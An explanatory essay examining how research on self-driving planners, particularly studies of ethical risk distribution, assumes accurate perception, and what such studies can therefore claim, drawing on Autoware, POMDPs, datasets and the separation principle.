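# Assuming Accurate Perception in Studies of Driving Decisions, and What Those Studies Can Claim

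## How a self-driving car gets from sensor data to a decision

A self-driving car's cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) record its surroundings. A perception module turns those recordings into a description of who and what is nearby, and a planner uses that description to choose what the car does next. Researchers who study how such a car should decide, whether for safety or ethics, often study the planner alone. They give it an exact, up-to-date description of the traffic, usually from a simulator or a labelled recording, and examine its choices. On a public road, the car has to infer that description from its sensor data, and the inference can miss people, misplace them or arrive late.

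In an invented example, a car is travelling at 8 metres per second (about 18 mph) along a street with vehicles parked on its right. A pedestrian steps out between a van and the car parked beyond it, 8.8 metres ahead. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 5.3 metres to stop. That leaves 3.5 metres, or a little over 0.4 seconds, for the car to get from the first trace of the pedestrian in its sensor data to the start of braking. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the preliminary account of the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a similar real case. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a driverless Waymo car doing 17 mph struck a nine-year-old, who had minor injuries, as she crossed between two vehicles in a stopped queue.

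### The stages

Developers have traditionally divided the software into modules that run one after another. The usual reasons, given in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), are that modular systems are easier to debug and that engineers can replace one part without rebuilding the others. Autoware, an open-source driving system with public documentation, is a convenient example.

The car's sensors first turn light, laser echoes and radio echoes into camera images, point clouds (sets of points in space, each marking where a laser pulse hit something) and radar objects. Autoware's *Perception component design* describes how the perception module combines these with the car's position and a map of the lanes. While the pedestrian is still behind the van, the data may contain no trace of a person, but the module can work out that the area is hidden. It produces an occupancy grid, a map of the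 surroundings divided into small cells, which marks the blind spots from which something might emerge.

Detection and classification process the sensor data one frame at a time and return a position, an orientation, a shape and a class for each object. The detector scores every candidate and drops those below a threshold. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* gives thresholds of 0.35 for the standard laser-based detector and 0.2 for a camera-based alternative. When only a pedestrian's shoulder and leg show past the edge of a van, few laser points land on the pedestrian, and the score may fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold detects such people earlier but also produces more detections of objects that do not exist. Detection also depends on resolution. The standard detector sorts laser points into cells 0.32 metres wide, not much less than the width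 of a person seen from the side, and an optional short-range detector uses cells half as wide.

A single frame doesn't show motion, so a tracker matches detections across frames, gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity. Autoware's tracker publishes its output ten times a second by default. To compensate for processing delay, it moves each object along its estimated course to where it should be at the time of publication. It can also continue tracking an object for a while when a detector misses it. A pedestrian's position in the output may therefore be calculated from earlier detections, and the tracker has very little data for that calculation if the pedestrian first appeared two frames ago.

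The prediction stage uses the tracked objects and the lane map to generate possible paths for each object over the next several seconds, with a probability for each path. For the pedestrian, one path might lead across the road and another might end at the van's corner. Sensors don't measure intentions, so this stage would involve guesswork even if every current position were exact.

The planner receives all this, along with the route, the traffic lights and the car's own speed. It outputs a trajectory, a series of positions with speeds and accelerations, which in Autoware's *Planning component design* usually covers ten seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. Two of the planner's optional modules are relevant to the parked van. The "run-out" module, which is on by default, slows or stops the car for anyone moving toward its path. It relies on detected objects, so it cannot respond to a pedestrian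 whom the perception module has not yet found. The "occlusion spot" module, which is off by default, slows the car near places from which somebody could emerge. An emergency brake also works directly from the point cloud, as a last layer in case perception fails.

The control component turns the trajectory into commands. In Autoware's *Control component design*, these commands are a target steering angle, speed and acceleration, which an adapter converts into pedal positions for the particular vehicle.

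Not every car separates perception from planning so clearly. In end-to-end designs, engineers train the two together, and information passes between them in forms that no person specified. The term "end-to-end" is used loosely, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that these systems still have structure, which training has shaped around the final driving behaviour. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose perceptual part passes on both recognisable objects and embeddings, which are long strings of numbers whose meaning comes from training. Even the learned planner that Autoware offers as an alternative takes in a list of tracked objects. Current systems therefore still use object lists, though in some of them the planner also receives much more information.

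### The object list

An object list is the description that the perception module hands to the planner: for each road user a class, a position, a size, a heading and a velocity. Autoware adds an identity number, a confidence for the class, and a probability that the object exists at all. For the street with the parked van, shortly after the pedestrian appears, the list might look like this (invented values, with distances from the middle of the car's front bumper):

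| ID | Class (confidence) | Probability of existing | Position | Size | Heading | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Truck (0.81) | 0.99 | 5.3 m ahead, 3.0 m right | 5.6 × 2.0 m | Same as the car | 0 m/s |
| 12 | Car (0.97) | 0.96 | 11.8 m ahead, 3.0 m right | 4.4 × 1.8 m | Same as the car | 0 m/s |
| 15 | Bicycle (0.74) | 0.92 | 31.0 m ahead, 3.2 m left | 1.8 × 0.6 m | Oncoming | 4.6 m/s |
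| 19 | Pedestrian (0.58) | 0.47 | 8.9 m ahead, 1.9 m right | 0.5 × 0.5 m | Into the road | 0.6 m/s |

This omits most of what the sensors recorded. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on joining perception to prediction, notes that the interfaces in modular systems often pass on only a few descriptors, such as position and velocity, and that errors accumulate from stage to stage. The planner has no access to the image, so it cannot detect that entry 19 is a child looking the other way.

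Suppose the pedestrian is really 8.8 metres ahead and walking at 1.2 metres per second, twice the speed in the list. The car will reach that point in 1.1 seconds if it does not brake. If the list were correct, the pedestrian would by then be about 1.2 metres to the right of the car's centre line, just clear of its side. With the true values, the pedestrian will be only 0.6 metres to the right, in front of the headlight. A planner with a sensible safety margin would brake in both cases, but the margin is there because the list is unreliable. The list could also omit someone entirely, such as a second child standing behind the van.

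### The reliable-perception assumption

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) express this compactly in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. Let W be the true state, the actual positions and motions of all road users (often called ground truth). Let O be the object list and E the error in that list. Then O = W + E, and a planner π chooses the action π(O) = π(W + E). The addition isn't literal, since a child missing from the object list is not a quantity that can be subtracted, but the formula shows where the error enters the decision.

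The reliable-perception assumption is that the planner receives the true state, or an estimate with negligible error, without delay, so O = W at every moment. It has five parts.

1. The list contains everyone present. If the pedestrian has no entry, engineers speak of a missed detection.
2. The list contains nobody else. A false detection, say a pedestrian conjured from a bin and a signpost, can make the car brake hard with a cyclist close behind.
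3. The classes are right. Someone pushing a bicycle, entered as a cyclist, gets a cyclist's predicted path.
4. The positions and velocities are right, and so are the sizes and headings.
5. The list is current. At 8 metres per second, an uncorrected list that is 0.2 seconds old puts a stationary person 1.6 metres too far away, which is nearly half of the 3.5 metres to spare.

The first four items correspond to the four kinds of error that Piazzoni and colleagues distinguish. The age of the list is a separate item because a list can describe an earlier moment correctly and still be out of date.

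A simulator easily supplies all five. ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, maintains a common format for messages between simulation programs, and its *osi3::GroundTruth Struct Reference* (2022) sets the rules for the message that carries the true state. This message must describe the whole simulated environment, over an area larger than the car's sensors cover between them, and may not use the class "unknown". It has a single timestamp because ground truth has no built-in delay. A different message, described in ASAM's *osi3::SensorData Struct Reference* (2022), carries objects as a sensor perceived them, with separate fields for when the measurement was made and when the data became available. A researcher who connects a planner to the ground-truth message makes the reliable-perception assumption, whether or not they state it in the resulting paper.

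The true state also includes the child behind the van. Even flawless sensors would miss the child, since no camera on the car can see through a van, so the assumption gives the planner more than perfect sensing could. A researcher could adopt a weaker version, with exact entries for everyone in view and none for anyone else. This would remove sensor errors but leave the blind spots. Developers of real systems do not necessarily promise even that much accuracy. Autoware lists "error-free recognition" among the non-goals of its perception component, and aims only to provide a platform on which users might achieve it.

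### Decisions with a known state and with a partly observed one

Decision theory has a separate model for each situation. In a Markov decision process (MDP) the planner has the current state at every step. The model consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T for the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward R that scores the results. A solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state:

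MDP: (S, A, T, R), with aₜ = π(sₜ)

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) the state is there but the planner does not receive it. It receives observations from a set Ω, and a further rule Z gives the probability of each observation in each state. In a car, the object list is such an observation. The planner then works from a belief b, a probability distribution over the possible states given everything observed and done so far:

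POMDP: (S, A, T, R, Ω, Z), with aₜ = π(bₜ) and bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The choice of model changes how the car should respond to the parked van. Let p be the probability that somebody is about to step out, H the harm of a collision, and c the harm of the delay from slowing down, and suppose that slowing down prevents the collision. The car should slow when p × H is greater than c. If a collision counts as ten thousand times worse than the delay, the car should slow whenever p exceeds one in ten thousand, which is probably most of the time on a street near a school. If the planner is given the true state, p is either 1 or 0, so the car slows when somebody is about to cross and otherwise drives past at full speed. In that model, slowing for an empty gap has no value, and neither does edging left for a better view past the van, because the planner already has all the information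 the view could provide.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Researchers test planners in two main ways. One is the open-loop test, which scores a planner's proposed paths against a recording of a human driver. Suppose the driver braked for a pedestrian while the car's sensors recorded the scene. At each moment in the recording, the planner proposes a path, and the researcher measures how far it is from the path the driver took. The next frame comes from the recording regardless of what the planner proposed. If the planner brakes half a second late, its score drops somewhat, but the next frames show a car that the human driver has already slowed down, so the test doesn't record the collision the planner would have caused.

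In a closed-loop test, each action takes effect and changes the next observation. If the planner brakes late, the simulated car is closer to the pedestrian at the next step and has fewer options, so small mistakes can grow. Waymo trains and tests its driving software in a closed-loop simulator that can also generate artificial camera and lidar data. Many simulators do not generate sensor data. A simulator can carry out every action accurately and still give the planner the true state at each step, so the term "closed-loop" in a paper is not evidence that the planner was tested with realistic perception.

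### Two kinds of claim

Suppose planner A injures fewer simulated pedestrians than planner B in a closed-loop test where both receive the true state as input. This supports the claim that A chooses better given accurate input, but it does not establish that a car with planner A would harm fewer people. The test compared π(W) for the two planners, whereas the comparison on the road is between values of π(W + E), and E depends partly on the planner because where the car drives affects what its sensors can detect. Planner A may do better in the test because it passes people with very little room, which is harmless when every position is exact. The test cannot show whether A would still do better with a list like the one in the table as input.

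Researchers disagree about how far separate tests can close this gap. Watanabe and Wolf (2018), in *Verisimilar Percept Sequences Tests for Autonomous Driving Intelligent Agent Assessment*, call an urban road a partially observable environment. Yet they see no strong need for realistic sensor models when testing decisions in a simulator, because their scheme has already tested perception on real sensor data and later adds trials on a closed course and then on the road. Piazzoni and colleagues object to evaluating perception and planning only separately, because adequacy is a property of the combination. They seem to be right about the parked-van street, where whether a speed error of 0.6 metres per second is tolerable depends on how much room the planner leaves, which a test of the perception module doesn't measure.

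Evidence about harm on real roads, by contrast, does not isolate the planner's effect. Waymo reported in December 2025, after more than 100 million driverless miles, that its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers in the places where it operates. That comparison covers the whole system, so the sensors, perception and choice of streets may also account for some of the difference.

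## How studies of ethical driving build the assumption in, and why

Researchers who study ethical driving usually ask how a car should divide risk between its occupants and the people around it. To calculate anyone's share, the planner needs at least that person's position and speed. In three studies published between 2022 and 2026, researchers supplied this information in different forms but always left out the errors a perception module would introduce.

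### Risk as probability times harm

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, published formulas for risk that later researchers have reused and modified. Their planner repeats the same steps throughout a drive. It generates many possible trajectories and calculates a risk for every road user on each one. It sets aside any trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless there is no alternative, and then carries out the one with the lowest cost. Risk here is an expected value:

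R = p × H

where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do to the person concerned, on a scale from 0 to 1. To find p, the planner uses a neural network that predicts each road user's future position as a bell-shaped distribution around a most likely path. It then calculates the chance that the car's own planned path will coincide with that position. For H, the researchers fitted a curve to US crash records, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and people without that protection. When A and B collide, the harm to A is:

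Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

H_A = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv_A − c_area))

The m's are masses, the v's are speeds, α is the angle between the two directions of travel, and c₀, c₁ and c_area are constants from the crash data. The value of c_area depends on where the impact occurs. The first line assigns most of the change in speed to the lighter party, and the second converts that change into a probability of serious injury. The researchers deliberately left out age, gender and other personal characteristics.

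On the street with the parked van, a car doing 8 metres per second meets a pedestrian stepping out at 1.2 metres per second and an oncoming cyclist doing 4.6. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, reuse the harm formula with c₀ = 4.457 and c₁ = 0.177. For a 1,500-kilogram car, with speeds in metres per second and no adjustment for the area of impact, the formula gives a harm of about 0.043 for the pedestrian and 0.087 for the cyclist in a head-on collision. The harm to the car's occupants is between 0.012 and 0.013 in either case.

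The planner then scores each trajectory on several ethical principles. For n road users, the three main terms are:

Bayes: J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

Equality: J_E = the sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of road users, divided by the number of pairs

Maximin: J_M = (the largest Hᵢ)^γ, with γ ≥ 1

The Bayes term is the average risk, which a utilitarian would minimize. The equality term is the average gap between two people's risks. The maximin term, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, is the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Since H is less than 1, a larger γ reduces the influence of this term.

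Suppose that staying in lane gives the car a 10% chance of hitting the pedestrian, while steering left gives it a 4% chance of hitting the pedestrian and a 4% chance of hitting the cyclist. The scores are then as follows (invented probabilities, risks in thousandths):

| Trajectory | Risk to pedestrian | Risk to cyclist | Risk to occupants | Bayes term | Equality term | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
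| Stay in lane | 4.3 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 43 |
| Steer left | 1.7 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 87 |

Staying in lane has the lower average risk and the lower worst harm, while steering left shares the risk more evenly. The choice therefore depends on the weights. It also depends on γ, because at γ = 1 the maximin term is many times larger than the other two. Geisslinger and colleagues gave the principles equal weight in their tests and left the final values to public agreement. They also included a responsibility term, which gives less weight to the risk to someone who created the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

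All these calculations start from an object list. The positions and speeds come directly from it, and a real planner would have to estimate the masses from each road user's class and size. The Bayes term covers "all detected road users", so a person the perception module missed would not count in it. Geisslinger and colleagues list perception, including the detection and localisation of other road users, first among the uncertainties that make collisions possible. They then model only the uncertainty in prediction, which they consider one of the most significant causes.

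They tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations, some taken from recordings and others hand-made to be dangerous. The other road users follow fixed paths and do not react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility term. They compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk. The 100 highest risks in each group were clearly lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one for people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, and about the same for the car itself.

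The simulation had no perception errors, and the ethical planner scored better than the selfish one on calculated risk. Yet in the collisions that occurred, the two planners did similar amounts of harm to road users outside the car. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to unavoidable inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, later tested the original planner on 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios. It completed 70.70% of them and caused 22.35 units of harm in total (the sum of the harm values from each collision). Their own version, with a different predictor and an extra cost term, completed 77.95% and reduced total harm to 18.16. However, harm to vulnerable road users rose slightly, from 3.11 to 3.45, which Wei and Wang suggest may come from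 the weight on their new term. Even with exact perception, whether their version is more ethical depends on whose harm matters most.

Geisslinger and colleagues concede in their discussion that ethical decisions require a valid model of risk, and that theirs is simplified because it includes only the uncertainty from prediction. They add that any bias in the model would automatically influence the planner's decisions.

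### Learning to reduce the risk to others

Li and Okhrin's system, EthicAR, keeps the risk formulas but uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to choose the car's movements. Because their subject is ethical decision-making, they explicitly "assume the existence of a reliable perception module" that supplies accurate information in real time.

At each step, EthicAR receives 61 numbers. Five describe the car's own motion and place on the road, and eight describe the next two points on its route. The other 48 cover the eight nearest vehicles and up to four other road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Each of these is described by four numbers: the distance along the road, the distance to the side, and the relative speed in each direction. The input contains no sizes or measure of confidence, and its format does not distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist.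 It also cannot include a fifth pedestrian at a busy crossing.

Li and Okhrin formally treat the task as a POMDP, the model for a planner that cannot observe the whole state. Their concern is that a single moment gives too little context for a good decision, so they give the program a memory of recent observations. They don't suggest that the observations themselves might be wrong, so their use of a POMDP is consistent with assuming reliable perception.

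The program outputs a target speed, a sideways position and a time in which to reach them, which conventional controllers convert into steering and acceleration. During training, the program earns rewards for making progress, keeping to the desired speed and arriving. It must also keep an ethical cost, which combines the Bayes, equality and maximin terms with equal weights, below a fixed limit. A neural network predicts where other vehicles will go so that this cost can be calculated. For pedestrians and cyclists, Li and Okhrin used the actual future paths from the recording, with some random noise added.

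EthicAR does not receive these recorded futures as input, so it can't look ahead while it drives. But the same calculation produces the risk scores in the final test, so the researchers relied on exact knowledge of the traffic twice, once for the planner's input and once to score its choices.

The calculation of collision probability also uses a shortcut that depends on accurate positions. It first checks whether the outlines of the car and the other road user would overlap if both followed their expected paths. If they would not, it sets the probability to zero, so it accounts for uncertainty about position only when the expected paths already collide. A pedestrian whose expected path clears the car by ten centimetres therefore adds nothing to the calculated risk. This saves a lot of computing, but an estimate of the pedestrian's position can be wrong by more than ten centimetres.

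Training took place in MetaDrive, a simulator that can replay recorded traffic, on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's public recordings. The researchers then tested the programs on 75 scenarios that they had held back. They included a standard program with no penalty for risk, as well as selfish and ethical versions of each method. With a cost limit of 0.6, the average risks to other road users were:

| Method | Risks penalised in training | Risk to others |
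|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | None (standard) | 0.398 ± 0.177 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | The car's own (selfish) | 0.164 ± 0.112 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Everyone's (ethical) | 0.158 ± 0.135 |
| EthicAR | The car's own (selfish) | 0.099 ± 0.070 |
| EthicAR | Everyone's (ethical) | 0.071 ± 0.074 |

The 82% fall from 0.398 to 0.071 doesn't measure the effect of ethics alone, because the two programs also learn in different ways. The selfish version of EthicAR reached 0.099, so about nine-tenths of the improvement came without considering anyone outside the car. Li and Okhrin attribute this to a self-protective car taking smoother, safer paths, which also benefit people nearby. The ethical version did better than the selfish one at all three cost limits they tried, though the gap at a limit of 0.6 is small compared with the spread of the results.

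In one of their test scenes, which illustrates the behaviour behind these averages, the car is following a cyclist on a two-way road with congested traffic in the opposite lane. The standard program overtakes with an uncomfortably small gap at the side, while EthicAR stays behind and keeps the risk to others at about 0.1. EthicAR's choice looks right by ordinary standards of driving, and a car with mediocre perception might manage it too, because staying back requires less precision than squeezing past.

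In the paper's closing discussion, Li and Okhrin propose adding predictions for pedestrians and cyclists, which they expect to make the system more ready for real roads. They don't return to the perception module there.

### Choosing when a collision is unavoidable

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, study emergencies in which braking is not enough. Their program then takes over from the ordinary driving software and can keep course, swerve left or swerve right.

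The program in this study receives 40 numbers, including the car's speed, its number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in the way of each option. Supplying these counts assumes much more than an accurate object list. A real car would have to detect everyone nearby, predict where each of them will be a moment later, and predict its own path through a violent manoeuvre to establish that a left swerve would hit two people.

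The researchers wrote 200 scenarios according to a codebook and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario is a single decision, with no simulated driving before or after it. The researchers illustrate one scenario with an image from the driving simulator CARLA, but the program takes only the 40 numbers as input. The codebook defines two correct answers for each scenario. The utilitarian answer is whichever option hits the fewest pedestrians, and the "Kantian" answer is always to keep course. Because the "Kantian" answer never varies, Mbrice and colleagues used it only to check that their software worked.

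For the utilitarian version, two college-age or college-recruited raters without training in ethics compared pairs of outcomes, and a reward model learned from their preferences. After training on that reward, the program gave the utilitarian answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). Without the human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a peak tends to be higher than a final test score, but the gap is wide. The 42.5% is also worse than it looks, because the program trained on human feedback never chose "swerve left", the correct answer in half of the 200 scenarios.

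Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters favoured self-sacrifice and inaction over actively redirecting harm, and that the program learned this preference. They acknowledge that two raters cannot represent the public. The 90.3% accuracy figure also needs careful interpretation, because the input includes the pedestrian counts. Apart from ties, a program could find every utilitarian answer by picking the smallest of three numbers. The experiment therefore tests how human feedback alters a simple rule. That is a reasonable thing to study, but the accuracy figures don't measure how well the program would judge a street scene. The paper's list of limitations covers the raters, the choice of ethical theories and the number of scenarios, but not perception.

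### Related work and a partial relaxation

Researchers with other approaches to ethics also assume accurate perception. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, score a car's behaviour from the viewpoints of a driver, a cyclist and a policymaker, and make the car look for a new path when any score falls below 0.7. In their one simulated case, a car is stuck behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road. The driver's score begins to fall once the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. At 11.5 seconds the score drops below 0.7, and the car crosses into the oncoming lane to overtake. It finishes in 18 seconds, compared with 35 for a car without this supervision. The scores depend on exact distances from the simulator, and the test includes no perception model.

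*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) relaxes part of the assumption. Its planner treats each road user's position, heading and velocity as uncertain. It also considers how uncertain other people may be about the car. For example, a driver who has the car in a blind spot cannot easily predict its next move, and so faces more risk from that move than the car's own calculation would show.

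Tolksdorf and colleagues tested this in 683 CommonRoad scenarios. A planner that balanced everyone's views of the risk reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%, compared with a planner that considered only its own view. The car's own risk rose by 7.5% to 8.7%. But the uncertainty applies to the motion of "sensed objects", so the study assumes that the car has detected every road user. It also assumes that the average estimate of each path is unbiased, which excludes a perception module that consistently places people too far away.

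The researchers' experience with prediction is a reason not to treat uncertainty as a solved problem, even in simulation. The neural network they used, which its developers had trained specifically for CommonRoad, often predicted physically impossible paths with too much confidence. When a predicted path required too much acceleration, the researchers substituted a simpler model that assumes constant speed and rate of turn.

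### Why researchers make the assumption

Assuming accurate perception makes faults easier to trace. If a complete driving system hits a simulated cyclist, the cause may be a missed detection, a bad prediction or a poor choice, and it can be hard to tell which. Exact input rules out a missed detection. Li and Okhrin give this reason, since they want their program to deal only with decisions. The reason is especially strong in ethics, because if a planner with exact information still puts most of the risk on cyclists, better sensors alone are unlikely to correct it. Whether a planner that is good with exact information remains good with imperfect information depends on conditions that decision theory can specify.

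Assuming accurate perception also greatly reduces the computation needed for training. Li and Okhrin trained each program for 1.5 million steps of a tenth of a second, or about 42 hours of driving. Their comparison required 21 versions, or nearly 900 hours, and they repeated the training with different random starting points. A simulator can produce 61 numbers per step with very little computation. To include perception, it would have to generate realistic camera images and lidar readings at every step, then run a detector on them.

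Hand-made scenarios also let researchers create as many near-collisions as an experiment requires, which they could not responsibly do with real pedestrians. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic. Li and Okhrin found that the ethical cost was close to zero for most of their training data, so they had to make the program revisit the few high-risk moments more often so that it would learn from them.

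Giving planners the same input also allows a fair comparison between them. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) compares planners this way in nuPlan, a public benchmark built on recorded traffic. In open-loop tests, a learned planner scored 0.90 and a simple rule-based one 0.30. In closed-loop tests with reacting traffic, the rule-based planner led by 0.76 to 0.67. Because both planners received the same object tracks, differences in perception can't explain the reversal. However, the researchers note that the simulated vehicles followed rules similar to those of the rule-based planner, which may have helped it.

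These are sound reasons to study a planner with exact input first, but weaker reasons to stop there, since a researcher could train the planner on the true state and still run a final test with errors in its input.

### Where the object lists come from

A more practical reason for the assumption is that the common research tools already supply object lists. They obtain them in different ways:

| Source | What it offers | Origin of the object list |
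|---|---|---|
| CommonRoad | Scenarios for testing planners | Recorded traffic and hand-made scenes |
| MetaDrive | A simulator that can replay recorded traffic | The simulator's own state or an imported recording |
| Waymo Open Motion Dataset | 574 hours of traffic from six US cities | Machine labelling after the drive |
| nuPlan | 1,282 hours of traffic from four cities, with a simulator | Machine labelling after the drive |

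CommonRoad has no sensor data, as Karnchanachari and colleagues note, so a researcher who wanted to include a perception module would first have to generate input for it. nuPlan includes camera and laser data for only 128 of its hours, because the full set of that data takes up more than 200 terabytes.

Researchers often call the tracks in the last two sources "ground truth", although they are largely the output of another perception system. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) describe how Waymo made its tracks in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*. After the usual detection and tracking, another network goes back over each object's whole track and corrects its position and size in every frame. Labelling by hand would have cost too much at this scale. The tracks were meant to let researchers concentrate on how road users behave, without having to deal with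 perception noise.

This offline method can use larger models than the perception module in a moving car, because it doesn't have to keep up with traffic, and it can use later data to interpret earlier data. If a pedestrian is half hidden in one frame and in full view a second later, the second view can improve the label for the first. The offline tracks are therefore much more accurate than a car's own object list, and a planner that uses them has information that a car on the road would not yet have when it had to decide.

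nuPlan's team used a similar method, with some differences that affect pedestrians and cyclists. According to Karnchanachari and colleagues, the last correction step applies only to vehicles. They also left out night driving and heavy rain, which would have made the labels less accurate. A planner's score on nuPlan therefore contains no evidence about those conditions. In closed-loop tests, vehicles can react to the simulated car, but pedestrians and cyclists always repeat their recorded movements, because the team found their behaviour hard to model.

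The same team ran a limited test of how much the better labels matter. They added random errors to the objects' sizes, positions and headings, in amounts based on the difference between offline and live perception. The learned planner's closed-loop score fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. But none of these errors removed a person from the list of objects, so the small loss does not show what happens when perception misses someone.

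Other datasets have less accurate tracks, produced by live perception during the drive. Karnchanachari and colleagues list several, including Argoverse and Lyft's dataset. A planner tested on these recordings receives real perception errors, even if the researcher treats the tracks as exact.

In a simulation, a labelling error does not invalidate the comparison between planners. If the label puts a cyclist half a metre too far left, the simulator uses that position for both the planner's input and the collision check, so the simulated world is consistent. The error matters when a researcher draws conclusions about real streets.

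People missing from the data are a more serious problem. The Waymo tracks mark when an object was out of range or hidden, but a child who stayed behind a van throughout the recording would not appear at all. The "ground truth" therefore omits anyone the recording car never detected. That car's blind spots may also be the wrong ones for a closed-loop test, because the simulated car can take a different path, from which different people would be visible or hidden.

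The labels may also make traffic look calmer than it is. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared Waymo's data with their own recordings of driverless taxis, filmed from a helicopter around Phoenix in 2023. The Waymo data contained too few short gaps between vehicles and too little abrupt braking. Offline processing is a plausible cause, since it smooths out sudden changes in motion. But Waymo's recordings date from before 2021 and come from several cities, and the driving software has changed since, so Zhang and colleagues don't attribute the difference to any single cause. A car puts others at most risk when gaps are short or braking is hard, and a planner trained on these recordings, as EthicAR was, may have had too few examples of those situations.

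## When a planner can be studied apart from perception

Control theorists have proved that, for one class of problems, an engineer can design a decision rule as if the state were known exactly, run it on estimates, and still get the best possible result. City driving is not in that class. A weaker result does cover driving, but it requires the planner to receive probabilities, and the planners in most of the ethical studies receive a single description of the traffic.

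### The separation principle

The proof applies to tasks such as keeping a car in the middle of its lane. Let x be the car's state (its distance from the centre of the lane, its heading and so on), u the steering correction and y what the sensors measure. Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, gives the standard model:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + v(t)

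y(t) = C·x(t) + e(t)

A, B and C are known matrices, v is random disturbance, such as gusts of wind, and e is measurement error. Both v and e are Gaussian, meaning they follow a bell curve. The cost is quadratic, so each step adds a weighted sum of the squared deviations and squared corrections.

If the controller had the exact state x, the best rule would be u = −L·x, where L is a matrix that the engineer calculates from A, B and the weights in the cost. The separation principle is that with noisy measurements the best rule is u = −L·x̂, with the same L, where x̂ is the best estimate of x from the data so far. A Kalman filter computes x̂ by correcting a running prediction with each new measurement. One team can therefore calculate L without knowing anything about the sensors, while another builds the filter without knowing the cost.

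Applying the full-information rule to an estimate in this way is called certainty equivalence. In *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, Derpich and Yüksel (2022) treat it as a special case of separation, which requires only that the best action depend on the data through the estimate x̂.

A single step shows why this works. Suppose the car is x metres off centre, a correction moves it to x + u, and the cost is (x + u)². Write x = x̂ + ε, where the error ε averages zero and has variance σ². Then:

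E[(x̂ + ε + u)²] = (x̂ + u)² + σ²

A worse sensor increases σ² and therefore the expected cost. But u does not affect σ², so the best correction is still −x̂, the same as if the estimate were exact. Over many steps, the argument holds only if σ² is also independent of earlier corrections, as it is when the dynamics are linear and the noise is Gaussian.

Even here, the theorem applies only to the best possible rule. Researchers usually compare planners that fall short of it, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the better of two such planners will still be better when both use estimates instead of the true state.

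### Where city driving breaks the conditions

Åström considers linearity a reasonable assumption for industrial processes that a controller holds near a fixed setting, though he notes that the quadratic cost is often controversial. Lane keeping on an open road resembles such a process, but the street with the parked van differs from it in at least four ways.

A quadratic cost rises smoothly and equally on both sides of a target, but driving costs are lopsided and jump when the car hits something. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) describes a car two metres wide approaching a traffic cone on a road six metres wide. Hitting the cone costs 10 and braking hard costs 5. The cone is two to three metres to one side of the car's centre line, so the car should carry on, but the perception module places it within one metre and the car brakes unnecessarily. With these costs, a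 20-centimetre error changes the decision if it moves the cone from 1.1 metres off centre to 0.9, because the side of the car is at 1 metre, but not if it moves the cone from 2.5 metres to 2.3.

Planners also work under collision constraints. Suppose a planner must stay at least half a metre from any pedestrian and chooses a path exactly half a metre from the estimated position. If the estimate is equally likely to be wrong in either direction, the path is too close about half the time. The planner needs an extra margin, and the right size depends on σ, which a certainty-equivalent rule ignores.

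A further difficulty is that a pedestrian is either present or absent, and the average of the two isn't a possible state of the street. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a similar case, in which a robot is almost certainly in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. A Kalman filter can't express this because it represents uncertainty as a single bell curve, and the average of the two floors is a place where the robot almost certainly isn't.

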